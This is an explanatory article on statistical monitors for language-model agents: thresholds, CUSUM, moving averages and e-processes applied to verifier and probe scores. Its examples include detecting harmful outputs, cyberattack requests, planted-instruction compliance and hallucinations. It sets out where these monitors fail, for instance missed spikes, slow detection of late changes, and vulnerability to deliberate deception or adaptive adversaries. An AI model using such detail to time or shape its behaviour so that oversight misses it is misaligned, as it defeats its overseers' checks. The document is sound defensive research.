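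The first experiment used MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The score came from a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution, and another model compared the final answers with the correct ones. Both thresholds and the evidence monitors kept false alarms within their limits, except that the anytime version exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. The anytime version also caught more wrong solutions than the other methods at low limits, partly because it exceeded those limits. The PAC version and the stricter threshold caught similar numbers, and conformal risk control caught more than the stricter threshold.

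The thresholds raised their alarms about halfway through the wrong solutions they caught, and the evidence monitors raised theirs much later. This comparison may overstate the thresholds' advantage, because each monitor's average delay covers only the failures it caught. Suppose a threshold catches 50 failures, each at the halfway point, and an evidence monitor catches the same 50 at the same point and another 30 at the very end. The evidence monitor would do at least as well on every failure, but its average delay would be 69% of the solution instead of 50%.

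The second experiment looked for harmful content in two datasets. The first, FineHarm, contains single exchanges, which were scored by a small model trained to detect harm token by token. The two thresholds caught nearly all the harmful responses, more than the evidence monitors did, and caught them sooner. This is the strongest result for the simple rule, because the thresholds' shorter delay can't be explained by their catching fewer responses. The second dataset was Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people try to talk a model into harmful behavior over several turns. It was scored by Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and no monitor caught more than 80% of the successful attacks. The PAC version caught the most, but the thresholds were again faster.

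In the last experiment, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the process reward model with a signal that takes almost no extra computation, the log-probability Mistral assigned to the least likely token in each step. With false alarms limited to about 30%, the monitors caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions using the reward model's score, but only about 50% using the log-probabilities. All four monitors got substantially worse, so the choice of score mattered more here than the choice of alarm rule. However, log-probabilities are only the model's final output, and a probe reads activations that may contain much more information about an error.

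Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor inherits any weakness of the verifier, including its cost and its vulnerability to deliberate deception. The threshold λ is also fixed, so it can't adjust if scores vary with the step number. If a verifier gives every solution low scores at the start, when there is little to evaluate, λ has to be low enough to allow them and stays that low for the rest of the run. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work. A run with thousands of steps would then need thousands of thresholds, and few calibration runs would be long enough to help set the last ones.

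Gao set thresholds on activation probes in a similar way, using a high-probability bound. On two tasks that required one decision before the model responded, false alarms stayed within the 10% limit, at 2.0% and 8.7%. On a third task, predicting whether an agent would carry out planted instructions, Gao calibrated the threshold on 100 cases, and the bound put the false-alarm rate at no more than 8.9%. The rate on 75 new cases was 18.7%. If the new cases had come from the same distribution as the old ones, a rate this high would have had a probability of about 0.2%. The new tasks probably differed from those used for calibration, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

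### How Google's probes summarise many tokens

A probe's score for a single token can be erratic, so developers often combine several scores before applying a threshold. Kramár and colleagues compared ways of doing this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much. They tested the probes on prompts that contained whole code repositories, and the benign prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

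A probe that averages over all tokens fails on long prompts where only a short part is harmful. A harmful request of 100 tokens among 900,000 contributes only about one nine-thousandth of the average. The linear probe that averages this way missed 99% of the long attacks. An attention probe gives each token a learned weight, which should help it focus on the harmful part, but it still missed 88%.

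One alternative is an exponential moving average, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic had proposed for long prompts. If z_j is the linear probe's output for token j, the average starts at zero and follows

E_j = αz_j + (1 − α)E_{j−1},

with α = 0.5. Because the final score is the highest value of E_j, harmless text before or after an attack can no longer dilute it.

Kramár and colleagues' own design, MultiMax, drops averaging altogether. A small neural network first transforms each activation into a vector y_j. Several learned scoring directions v_h, called heads, then each pick out the token with the highest score, and the probe adds up these maxima:

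f = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j).

The third alternative takes the highest mean over any ten consecutive tokens. Each token has a score v_j and a positive learned weight a_j, so for one head the mean at token t is

m_t = (a_{t−9}v_{t−9} + … + a_t v_t)/(a_{t−9} + … + a_t),

and the final score is the largest m_t. If one token has a very large weight, the mean is close to that token's score, so a brief signal can survive the averaging.

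The last column of the table below is a weighted average of the error rates on nine test sets. It penalises false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
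| Attention, all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention, highest ten-token mean | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

The moving average and MultiMax catch nearly all the long attacks but raise many false alarms. The moving average also flagged 75% of a set of harmless conversations about cybersecurity, and a version of MultiMax with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long benign prompts. One reason is that the maximum score tends to rise with the number of tokens, even when nothing is wrong. If healthy scores were independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one token in 1,000 would exceed 3.09 and one in 900,000 would exceed 4.73. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on shorter prompts by minimising a weighted error, which does not guarantee any limit on false alarms. Among the probes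 in their table trained only on short prompts, the ten-token mean gave the best balance, and it reliably beat the linear ones when they repeated the comparison on resampled data.

In these results, each probe reads a complete prompt and classifies it once. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe can flag a response partway through or how long that would take. The highest moving average and the highest ten-token mean would still be easy to use during a run, because the monitor could raise the alarm at the first token where the value exceeds the threshold. MultiMax is less suitable for long runs. Each head's maximum can only rise as the run continues, so moderately high but unrelated scores 100,000 tokens apart could together push the total over the threshold.

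### The same rules on the factory floor

These rules are older than language models. On Walter Shewhart's control chart of 1924, an inspector plots each measurement and investigates any that falls outside fixed limits. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor is a Shewhart chart with one limit, applied to a verifier's score. In 1959 S. W. Roberts introduced a chart that plots an exponential moving average, calculated with the same formula the probe above uses. He called it a geometric moving average, according to Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*. When α = 1, Roberts's chart is the same as Shewhart's.

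An ordinary rolling mean behaves much like an exponential one. SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* gives the conversion α = 2/(w + 1) for a window of w observations. An α of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a window of only three tokens, and an α of 0.18 to a window of ten.

Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated how quickly Roberts's chart detects shifts of different sizes in independent, normal observations. They used two-sided limits, so a one-sided alarm has about twice the average run length before a false alarm. The table below compares their best moving average for each shift with a threshold of 3.72 on single scores, both at an average run length of about 10,000 tokens. Delays include the token that triggers the alarm.

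| Shift, in standard deviations | Delay with a single-score threshold | Delay with the best moving average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1,600 | 47.7 |
| 1 | about 305 | 15.2 |
| 2 | about 23 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, the best moving average and CUSUM both detect the change in about 15 tokens. Lucas and Saccucci compared the two over a wide range of settings and found little practical difference. A threshold on a moving average therefore already accumulates evidence, and it needs no log-likelihood ratios. However, the average may be well below normal when the change comes and then has to climb back, a problem CUSUM avoids by resetting to zero. In one of Lucas and Saccucci's examples, starting low raised the moving average's delay from about 10 observations to 13.

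The best α rises with the size of the shift, from about 0.1 for a shift of one standard deviation to slightly below 0.3 for two and about 0.5 for three. The 0.5 that Kramár and colleagues used therefore suits a probe whose scores jump sharply when an attack begins, but it would be slow to detect a small shift.

The table also shows how much a better score helps the single-score threshold. If a developer improved a probe so that the shift grew from one standard deviation to two, the threshold would detect the shift in 23 tokens instead of 305.

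### A lone spike

A single-score threshold has a clear advantage when trouble shows in only one token. Suppose healthy scores again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one token scores 4.5 before the scores return to normal. A healthy token scores that high about once in 300,000 tokens. The score exceeds the threshold of 3.72 and triggers an alarm immediately. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 adds 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 to its sum. The sum is usually near zero in a healthy run, and the threshold for an average run length of 10,000 is about 7.35, so CUSUM misses more than nine in ten of these spikes. A plain ten-token mean rises by only 0.45, which is less than 1.5 times its standard deviation.

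CUSUM misses the spike because it was designed for a shift to a mean of 1. A score of 4.5 would be very rare even after that shift, so it is only moderate evidence that the shift has happened. A CUSUM designed for a shift of 4 would add 10 to its sum and raise the alarm. *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (Moustakides, 2014) shows that for a large enough shift, the optimal CUSUM is the same as a threshold on single observations. This holds when the required average run length is no more than 1/Φ(−μ/2), where μ is the shift in standard deviations and Φ(−μ/2) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −μ/2. For a run length of 1,000, μ must be at least 6.2, and the average delay is then 1.001 observations.

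An operator can also use both rules at once. With a single-score threshold of 3.89 and a CUSUM threshold of about 8.05, each rule alone has an average run length of 20,000 tokens, and the combination has an average run length of about 10,000. The spike still triggers an alarm immediately, and the delay for a shift of one standard deviation grows only from 15 tokens to about 16. Lucas and Saccucci recommend a similar combination, in which a moving average is used alongside wide limits on single observations.

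They advise against it, however, when the data contain occasional outliers, because single-observation limits are extremely sensitive to them. For such data they suggest ignoring one extreme value and raising the alarm only if the next is also extreme. The right policy for a probe depends on what causes its spikes. A single high score may mark the moment when an agent decides to delete a database, or the probe may just be reacting oddly to an unusual token. The developer would have to look at spikes in healthy runs to find out.

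A single-score threshold loses some of its advantage on spikes in long runs. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over 148,000 independent tokens, the threshold has to rise to 4.96, so a spike of 4.5 no longer triggers an alarm.

The single threshold is also useful when an alarm has value only on the first observation after the change. Moustakides proves it optimal for this case. If the alarm can come on either of the first two observations, a rule with some memory does better. Tajer and Heydari (2026) derive one in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* that combines the likelihood ratios of the last two observations. In their simulations of a one-standard-deviation shift, with an average run length near 100, this rule raised the alarm in time with a probability of 19.2%, compared with 17.6% for the single-observation threshold and 9.9% for CUSUM.

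Such a short average run length would be impractical for an agent. At an average run length of 10,000 tokens, the single-score threshold detects the same shift within ten tokens about 3% of the time, while CUSUM does so about a quarter of the time. The threshold does better than CUSUM only when the deadline is a few tokens, and even then it catches fewer than 2% of the shifts.

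## The case for tests that stay valid however long the run lasts

A threshold calibrated on whole runs limits false alarms only if new runs resemble the calibration runs in both length and content. Sadhuka and colleagues want a false-alarm limit that covers every step at once, because the operator checks the monitor after each action without knowing how many more will follow. Statisticians call a test with this property anytime-valid.

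Ordinary significance tests do not stay valid when they are repeated throughout a long run. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once on healthy data, but a 64% chance of at least one if it is run on 20 separate stretches. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this effect while monitoring a language model that grades another model's output. The grader repeatedly scored a fixed set of answers that people had already graded, and Li tracked the gap between its grades and the human ones. After every new grade, a z-test at the 5% level checked whether the recent average gap differed from its usual value. The grader never changed, yet the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

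### Betting against normal behaviour

An anytime-valid test can be understood as a series of bets that something is wrong. The bettor starts with $1, chooses a stake before each observation and can never lose more than the money in hand. The bets are designed to be fair when nothing is wrong, so in that case the bettor's wealth M stays the same on average at each step, whatever has happened before. A process with these properties is called a test martingale. Large winnings are evidence that something is wrong.

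In the earlier coin example, a head was 1.6 times as probable after the change as before it, and a tail was 0.4 times as probable. A bettor whose wealth is multiplied by the matching ratio after each flip breaks even on average while the coin is fair, because (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1. Any running product of likelihood ratios is a test martingale for the same reason.

An e-process is a non-negative running measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time, for every distribution that counts as normal. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) describe e-processes as generalising likelihood ratios to cases where "normal" covers many distributions instead of one.

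The limit on false alarms comes from an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Let M be an e-process, and raise the alarm at the first step τ where M reaches 1/α. Choose any step n, and stop at τ or n, whichever comes first. The expected value of M at that moment is at most 1. If the alarm has gone off by step n, M is at least 1/α, and otherwise it is at least 0. Therefore

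1 ≥ (1/α) × P(τ ≤ n), so P(τ ≤ n) ≤ α.

The limit α is the same for every n, so the chance that a healthy run triggers an alarm is at most α, however long it lasts. For a limit of 5%, the alarm goes off when M reaches 20. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates the result with gambling, where the chance of ever doubling your money in a sequence of fair bets is at most one half.

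Ville also proved a converse, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) restates. If an event has a probability below α, some betting strategy multiplies the bettor's money by more than 1/α whenever the event occurs. For a single known pre-change distribution, every alarm rule with a false-alarm probability below α therefore corresponds to a betting strategy, so a developer who considers only betting strategies doesn't exclude any such rule.

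The inequality is somewhat conservative for data that arrive in steps, because wealth usually jumps past the threshold. For scores whose mean shifts by one standard deviation, a threshold of 20 gives an actual false-alarm probability of about 2.8%, below the 5% bound. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives an example in continuous time, where wealth cannot jump and the inequality becomes an equality. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to lower the threshold if the operator fixes a maximum run length in advance, but monitoring beyond that length may then break the guarantee.

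Bets can also work without a known distribution. Suppose a probe's score x lies between 0 and 1, and its average in a healthy run is at most 0.1 at every token, whatever came before. A bettor can multiply their wealth at each token by

1 + λ(x − 0.1),

where the stake λ is between 0 and 10 and may depend on earlier scores but not on x. This factor is never negative and averages at most 1 in a healthy run. With λ = 2, a score of 0.6 doubles the wealth and a score of 0.05 reduces it by 10%. Five consecutive scores of 0.6 turn $1 into $32, which is enough for an alarm. Li uses bets of this form and proves that they are valid for any bounded scores with the stated average. The scores need not be independent, follow a normal distribution or keep the same variance. The developer does have to know the healthy average, which may be hard for an unfamiliar task.

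### Testing whether a run will succeed

Sadhuka and colleagues apply this theory to agents in a method called E-valuator. A verifier scores each step, and the hypothesis under test is that the run will succeed. The evidence against it after t steps is

M_t = p_fail(S₁, …, S_t) / p_success(S₁, …, S_t),

the ratio of how probable the scores so far are among failing runs to how probable they are among successful ones. In a successful run, M is a test martingale. In a failing run, its logarithm grows at least as fast on average as that of any other e-process.

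The two densities are unknown, so E-valuator estimates their ratio. For each step t, it trains a logistic regression to predict the probability of success from the scores up to that step. It then converts this probability into a density ratio by correcting for the proportions of successes and failures in the training data, the same correction that a probe's log-odds need.

An alarm based on the predicted probability alone would not control false alarms, even if every prediction were correct. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of a verifier that assigns a 0.5% chance of success to 99% of runs and a 50% chance to the rest. Stopping every run with less than a 1% chance would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the first group is so large.

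Because the ratio is only an estimate, the threshold of 1/α loses its guarantee. A randomised version of Ville's threshold, which is lower at the final step, exceeded its false-alarm limit on four of the six datasets tested. E-valuator instead takes the highest M from each held-out successful run and calibrates its threshold on those values, much as Schirmer and colleagues do for their stricter threshold. For a total limit of 5%, this step requires at least 116 successful runs, and with fewer E-valuator never raises an alarm. In practice, its guarantee is therefore the same kind as the single threshold's, and e-process theory only supplies the statistic to calibrate.

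The experiments tested two tool-using agents, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step, on mathematics problems and question answering. The verifier was either Claude Haiku 3.5, which output a probability of success, or a process reward model, so none of the scores came from activations. The verifiers were weak, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with false alarms limited to 40%.

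| Monitor | Failing runs caught | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's probability, uncalibrated | 84% | 60% |
| Density ratio, randomised Ville threshold | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier's probability, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

E-valuator caught more failures than the calibrated threshold, the only other monitor that stayed within the false-alarm limit. Part of the gap arose because the calibrated threshold was stricter, producing less than a third of the false alarms it was allowed. It may have been stricter because models tend to state probabilities as round numbers, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Limits of 30% or 40% are also far too loose for an alarm that interrupts a working agent.

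E-valuator was also faster in most of these tests, although Schirmer and colleagues found that their thresholds were faster in their own comparison. On the MATH problems, with a limit of 30%, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8. Stopping runs early saved tokens but lost some correct answers. In one setting, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%.

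### Which kind of run, or when it changed

E-valuator classifies a run as one of two kinds and does not detect when a run changes from one to the other. On MATH, many of its alarms came right after the first action, when there was no earlier good behaviour for the run to depart from. Such an alarm may just mean that the problem is too hard for the agent.

In principle, an exact ratio would allow for late failures if the density for failing runs included runs that start well and go wrong later. But E-valuator trains a separate classifier for each step, on all the scores up to that step, so to handle a failure at step 2,000, the developer would need many runs of that length, including some that failed late.

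If the failing density instead describes runs that are bad from the start, a long healthy stretch lowers the evidence, as it does in Wald's test. In the earlier example, where the mean score moves from 0 to 1, the log evidence is near −500 after 1,000 healthy tokens, so the bettor's $1 has shrunk to about $10⁻²¹⁷. It then takes about 1,000 bad tokens to recover this loss and another six to reach the threshold of 20. If the trouble starts after 74,000 tokens, halfway through an average SWE-Marathon run, the evidence will have only just recovered when the run ends.

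The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the test is useless for late changes. A bettor can lose less by staking little until some evidence appears. Li's method does this by basing each stake on the average of the gaps observed so far. After a long healthy stretch, however, that average stays near zero for some time once something goes wrong, so the stakes grow slowly.

### Starting a new bet at every token

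Shin and colleagues address this by starting a new e-process at every token. One of them therefore starts just when the change occurs and has not lost value on the healthy data before it. An e-detector combines these e-processes by adding them up or taking the largest.

In gambling terms, the bettor invests a new dollar at every token. In a healthy run no bet makes money on average, so the total wealth M has an expected value no greater than the number of dollars invested. At any stopping time τ,

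average of M_τ ≤ average of τ.

Raising an alarm at M = 10,000 therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000, as in the earlier proof for the Shiryaev-Roberts rule. When the distributions before and after the change are both known, the Shiryaev-Roberts rule is the e-detector that uses the sum, and CUSUM is the one that uses the maximum.

The new part is that the proof works for any valid bets. Let L_t be the factor by which the newest observation multiplies every open bet. It replaces the likelihood ratio in the Shiryaev-Roberts formula, so the sum is

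M_t = L_t × (M_{t−1} + 1).

A developer who knows only that a probe's healthy scores average at most 0.1 can set L_t to 1 + λ(x_t − 0.1) and run this formula on the scores. The healthy scores may depend on each other, and their distribution may vary as long as the average stays at or below 0.1. If the best stake λ is unknown, the developer can average several e-detectors with different stakes, and the result is also an e-detector.

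Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' point differences in basketball games from 2010 to 2018. They assume only that no game has a margin above 80 points and that the team's average margin before the change is −1 or worse. With the average run length set to at least 1,000 games, the alarm comes in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team. They set the threshold without a model of basketball scores or a record of earlier seasons.

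This generality can require a lot of computation. If each e-process uses its own bets, the monitor must update all of them at every token, which adds up to about 11 billion updates over a run of 148,000 tokens. The formula above avoids this because all open bets share the same factor, so one multiplication updates the total. Some e-processes for very broad definitions of normal behaviour cannot share a factor.

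The threshold can also be higher than necessary. A developer who knows the healthy distribution or has plenty of healthy data can often lower it for the maximum version and still keep the required average run length. Otherwise, Shin and colleagues recommend the sum version, because it never alarms later than the maximum version at the same threshold.

### Average run length and false-alarm probability

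An e-detector gives a weaker guarantee than a single e-process. It keeps the average run length, the expected time to a false alarm, at A or more, but a false alarm may still be certain eventually. A single e-process limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α.

An average run length can also hide frequent early false alarms. A rule that raises a false alarm at the first token half the time and at token 20,000 otherwise has an average run length of about 10,000. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors rule this out, because the chance that a healthy run triggers an alarm within the first m tokens is at most m/A. If the bettor stops at the alarm or at token m, whichever comes first, they have invested at most m dollars, so their expected wealth is at most m. That expected wealth is also at least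 A times the probability of an alarm by token m.

This bound lets an operator choose a threshold A for a run with a known maximum length. To keep the chance of a false alarm over 148,000 tokens to at most 5%, the operator must set A to 2.96 million. For a run of any length, the bettor can put less and less money into each new bet, so that the initial stakes total at most $1. The weighted sum is then an e-process, Ville's inequality applies, and the threshold returns to 20. But later bets start with very little money, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time of the change.

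The table compares these choices for the one-standard-deviation shift. The delays are approximate and leave out small corrections, such as the one for overshoot. The last row uses a schedule that Saha and Ramdas suggest, in which stakes shrink in proportion to 1/(s(1 + ln s)²), where s is the starting token.

| Monitor | Guarantee in healthy runs | Delay if the change comes after 1,000 tokens | Delay if it comes after 74,000 tokens |
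|---|---|---|---|
| One e-process from the start, threshold 20 | At most 5% ever alarm | 1,006 | 74,006 |
| E-detector, threshold 10,000 | Average of at least 10,000 tokens to an alarm | 18 | 18 |
| E-detector, threshold 2.96 million | At most 5% alarm within 148,000 tokens | 30 | 30 |
| Shrinking stakes, threshold 20 | At most 5% ever alarm | 29 | 39 |

If the time of a possible change were known, a monitor could start one e-process then and would need only about six tokens to detect the change. Not knowing the time therefore adds about 24 tokens of delay under the 5% limit for a 148,000-token run, whereas starting only once adds thousands. The third row is the natural choice for an agent with a fixed token budget, and the last row suits a monitor with no set end.

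Both kinds of guarantee are harder to combine with fast detection when the monitor knows neither the healthy nor the failing distribution. For this case, Saha and Ramdas calculate the evidence against each distribution that could have produced the whole run and keep the smallest total, so the alarm comes only when no single distribution explains the run. Under a 5% limit on false alarms, such a monitor must usually raise no alarm in a run that is bad from the first token, because nothing in it changes. In a run that does change, there is a tiny chance that the healthy part looks just like the bad part, and the alarm may then never come. This makes the average delay infinite, so they instead prove that the delay is short with high probability, provided the healthy part is long enough for the change to stand out.

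### Experiments on streams that change

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses an e-detector that learns what to bet on. At each step, it estimates when a change might have occurred and trains a classifier to separate the data before that point from the data after. The return on the bet is the classifier's output on the next observation minus its average output on a calibration set of normal data. Because the classifier is fixed before the observation arrives, fitting it to noise cannot make the bet profitable.

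They tested this on restaurant reviews, photographs of birds and doctors' edits to clinical notes drafted by AI. In the reviews, for example, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The classifiers used either embeddings (vectors that a separate model computes to represent a text or image) or yes/no questions that a language model proposed. Across the three datasets, monitors with a learned measure generally detected the change sooner than those with a fixed one. On the reviews, even a fixed measure built from a description of the correct change was slow, because the description poorly matched the actual shift in the embeddings.

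An agent's activations are also vectors, so the same method could in principle look for a change that no probe was trained to find. But the theory assumes independent observations, and consecutive tokens are not independent. The version with proposed questions is also too slow to run at every token, since it took a median of 27 minutes to process a stream of a few hundred observations.

The false-alarm guarantee holds only in the limit of a large calibration set, because a small set gives an inexact average for normal data. In simulations, 30 calibration examples kept the average run length above its target, while 10 were too few for a target of 10,000. Even when the average run length meets its target, many monitors can raise false alarms in a long run. In the simulation with a fixed score, which had a standard deviation of 0.22, evidence tends to grow on normal data when the calibration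 average is too low by more than about 0.0125. More than a third of calibration sets of 30 have an average that low, as do about 4% of sets of 1,000. Nearly all monitors calibrated on such sets would raise a false alarm in a run of 148,000 observations. The average run length can still be long because monitors whose calibration average is too high almost never raise false alarms.

Li's comparison had no such error because the graded answers were fixed and the grader's original scores were on file, so the normal average was known exactly. Each stream had 1,200 items, with one re-scored answer for every five items, and any change came at item 300. Li compared the e-process and the repeated z-test with Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, whose threshold came from 60 unchanged streams. One change was a switch to a newer, slightly more lenient model, and another was a stricter grading prompt. Each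 table cell gives the figure for a dataset of assistant responses first, then the figure for a dataset of summaries.

| Method | False alarms without a change | Lenient model detected | Strict prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |
| Repeated z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Calibrated Page-Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |

The z-test was the fastest, but it raised a false alarm before the change in 16 of the 60 streams of assistant responses. The e-process needed a median of 498 items, or about 100 re-scored answers, to detect the lenient model in that dataset. It was faster than Page-Hinkley in three of the four combinations of change and dataset. The exception was the lenient model on summaries, where the e-process needed a median of 555 items and Page-Hinkley needed 550.

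These results are good evidence against repeating an uncorrected test, but weaker evidence for using a single e-process on a long agent run. Only about 60 re-scored answers came before the change, so the e-process had little time to fall in value on normal data.

### What silence certifies

All the guarantees so far limit false alarms. They do not establish that a run without an alarm is healthy, especially if the monitored process can adapt to what has happened. Shin and colleagues' limits on false alarms hold regardless of what causes the change or what follows it, but their bounds on detection delay assume that data after the change are independent of data before it.

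Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves a limit on harm that holds even for an adaptive process. The monitor counts bad outcomes over a planned number of tasks, H, and compares them with a reference rate the operator considers normal. It bets on many possible higher rates at once and stops the system permanently when the evidence reaches a threshold. The number of bad outcomes beyond the reference rate is then at most of order √H, apart from a logarithmic factor. If the number of tasks grows a hundredfold, the possible excess grows only a little more than tenfold, so it becomes a smaller share of all tasks.

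If such a monitor raises no alarm, the operator can therefore bound the number of extra bad outcomes but cannot conclude that there were none. The result also requires a trustworthy record of outcomes, such as a check of whether each task ended in a security violation. A probe provides only an estimate from activations. If its scores stay low, the same reasoning bounds the number of extra high scores, but the operator still needs separate evidence that bad actions produce high scores.

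## Does accumulating evidence help more than a better score?

A probe's developer can shorten the detection delay by improving the score or by adding up its evidence over several tokens. How much each helps depends on how far the score shifts when the change occurs. The table below assumes independent, normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and an average run length of 10,000 tokens. The AUC column shows how well the score separates bad tokens from good ones at each shift.

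| Shift, in standard deviations | AUC | Delay with a single-token threshold | Delay with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | about 305 | 18 |
| 2 | 0.92 | about 23 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.98 | about 4 | 2 |

The single-token delays follow a formula that Moustakides gives, one divided by the chance that a bad token crosses the threshold. The CUSUM delays are ln 10,000 divided by the KL divergence, which here is half the square of the shift. (Tuning the CUSUM threshold to an actual average run length of 10,000 lowers the 18 to about 15.)

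Accumulation cuts the delay by a factor of 17 for the weakest score but only by half for the strongest. To reach a delay of 18 tokens with a single-token threshold, the developer would have to raise the shift from 1 to about 2.1 standard deviations, which is equivalent to raising the AUC from 0.76 to 0.93. These figures favor accumulation because they assume that every token adds new evidence and that the change lasts until the alarm, and both assumptions often fail in real text.

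### A test on hallucinated passages

Itkin used the same data to measure how much a better score helps and how much accumulating evidence helps. The dataset, RAGTruth, contains answers, summaries and descriptions that six language models wrote from source material. Human annotators marked every span that contradicts the source or has no support in it. The test set has 2,700 passages (about 341,000 tokens), 943 of which contain at least one marked span.

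The monitor uses 33 features per token, none of which are activations. A companion paper, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), describes them. Twenty concern the text itself, such as whether a word also appears in the source. Seven come from a model that estimates whether a sentence follows from the source or contradicts it. The other six, which include log-probabilities, come from TinyLlama, a small language model run on the finished text.

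To justify treating the onset of a hallucination as a change point, Itkin modeled the annotators' labels as a Markov chain, in which each token's label depends only on the label before it. A hallucinated token follows a faithful one 0.4% of the time and another hallucinated one 90.7% of the time, so hallucinated spans average about 11 tokens. Letting the label depend on two, three or four earlier tokens improved the fit by less than 0.35% per extra token. Under the original one-token model, about 39% of spans have five tokens or fewer.

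The KL divergence between the features of hallucinated and faithful tokens came out at about 3.5 nats. For an average run length of 100, Lorden's bound then puts the shortest possible delay at ln 100/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The real detectors were much slower:

| Detector, at an average run length of 100 | Delay in tokens, for hallucinations caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score, threshold | 30.8 | 31% |
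| Nonlinear score, threshold | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent score, threshold | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent score, CUSUM | 11.5 | 24% |

The linear score comes from logistic regression and the nonlinear one from a large set of decision trees. Both use one token's features at a time. The recurrent score comes from a small neural network that processes the tokens in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones.

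Itkin split the 19.3-token gap between the slowest and fastest detectors into three parts. Replacing the linear score with the nonlinear one saved 12.9 tokens. Feeding the nonlinear score into CUSUM saved another 4.5, and replacing it with the recurrent score saved 1.9. Itkin then redrew the hallucinated passages at random 1,000 times to see how much the savings depended on the choice of passages. The 95% intervals were 8.8 to 17.0 tokens for the better score, 1.8 to 7.1 for accumulation and −1.0 to 4.7 for the recurrent network, so the last saving may be noise. When Itkin retrained the detectors with five random seeds, accumulation saved 3.4 tokens on average.

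About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from a better score and a quarter from accumulation. This agrees with the results of Schirmer and colleagues, whose single threshold raised alarms earlier than monitors that combined evidence. But the experiment probably understates the benefit of accumulation, because the 33 features already include running averages over the last 5, 10 and 20 tokens. Even the detectors without memory used this accumulated evidence, so the experiment measured only what CUSUM added to it.

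Token order played a larger role in the companion paper. A network that read each passage in both directions reached an AUC of 0.840, compared with 0.730 for logistic regression, and Itkin attributed 44% of the gain to order. Such a network can use a clear sign of hallucination to relabel the uncertain tokens before it. This improves the AUC, but the relabeling comes too late for a live alarm.

Some of the features also depend on text that a live monitor would not have yet. It could not compute a sentence's agreement with the source until the sentence is complete, or a token's relative position in the passage until the passage ends. If the delay experiment used these features unchanged, its measured delays are too short.

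### Most hallucinations went uncaught

The delays in the table cover only the hallucinations each detector caught, and the fastest detector caught the fewest. When Itkin counted every miss as a delay equal to the number of remaining tokens, the delays rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. An alarm before the onset also counted as a miss, but an alarm after the first hallucinated span ended still counted as a detection.

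A monitor that raised alarms at random would not do much worse by these measures. If it had a 1% chance of an alarm at every token, with 50 faithful tokens before the hallucination's onset and 70 tokens from the onset to the end, it would catch about 30% of such hallucinations. Its average delay would be about 30 tokens for those it caught and 58 tokens with misses included. This example is only an illustration, but it suggests that the linear detector performed close to chance. The recurrent detector also caught few hallucinations, though its alarms came much closer to the onset than random ones would.

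The detectors beat the random monitor by a wider margin under a stricter limit on false alarms. At an average run length of 200, the random monitor would catch 23%, while the recurrent CUSUM caught 32% and the nonlinear threshold caught 33%. The recurrent CUSUM caught more than it had at the looser limit, probably because it raised fewer alarms before the onset.

### How a score determines the delay

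Itkin's formula for the detection delay with an imperfect score follows from two approximations. One is that CUSUM's sum reaches a threshold h about h/E₁[Y] tokens after the change, since its increments Y then average E₁[Y].

While nothing is wrong, the average run length γ grows like e^(ωh), where ω is again the positive number for which e^(ωY) averages 1 on healthy tokens. The threshold must therefore be about (ln γ)/ω, and substituting this into the delay gives

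delay ≈ (ln γ)/I, where I = ω × E₁[Y].

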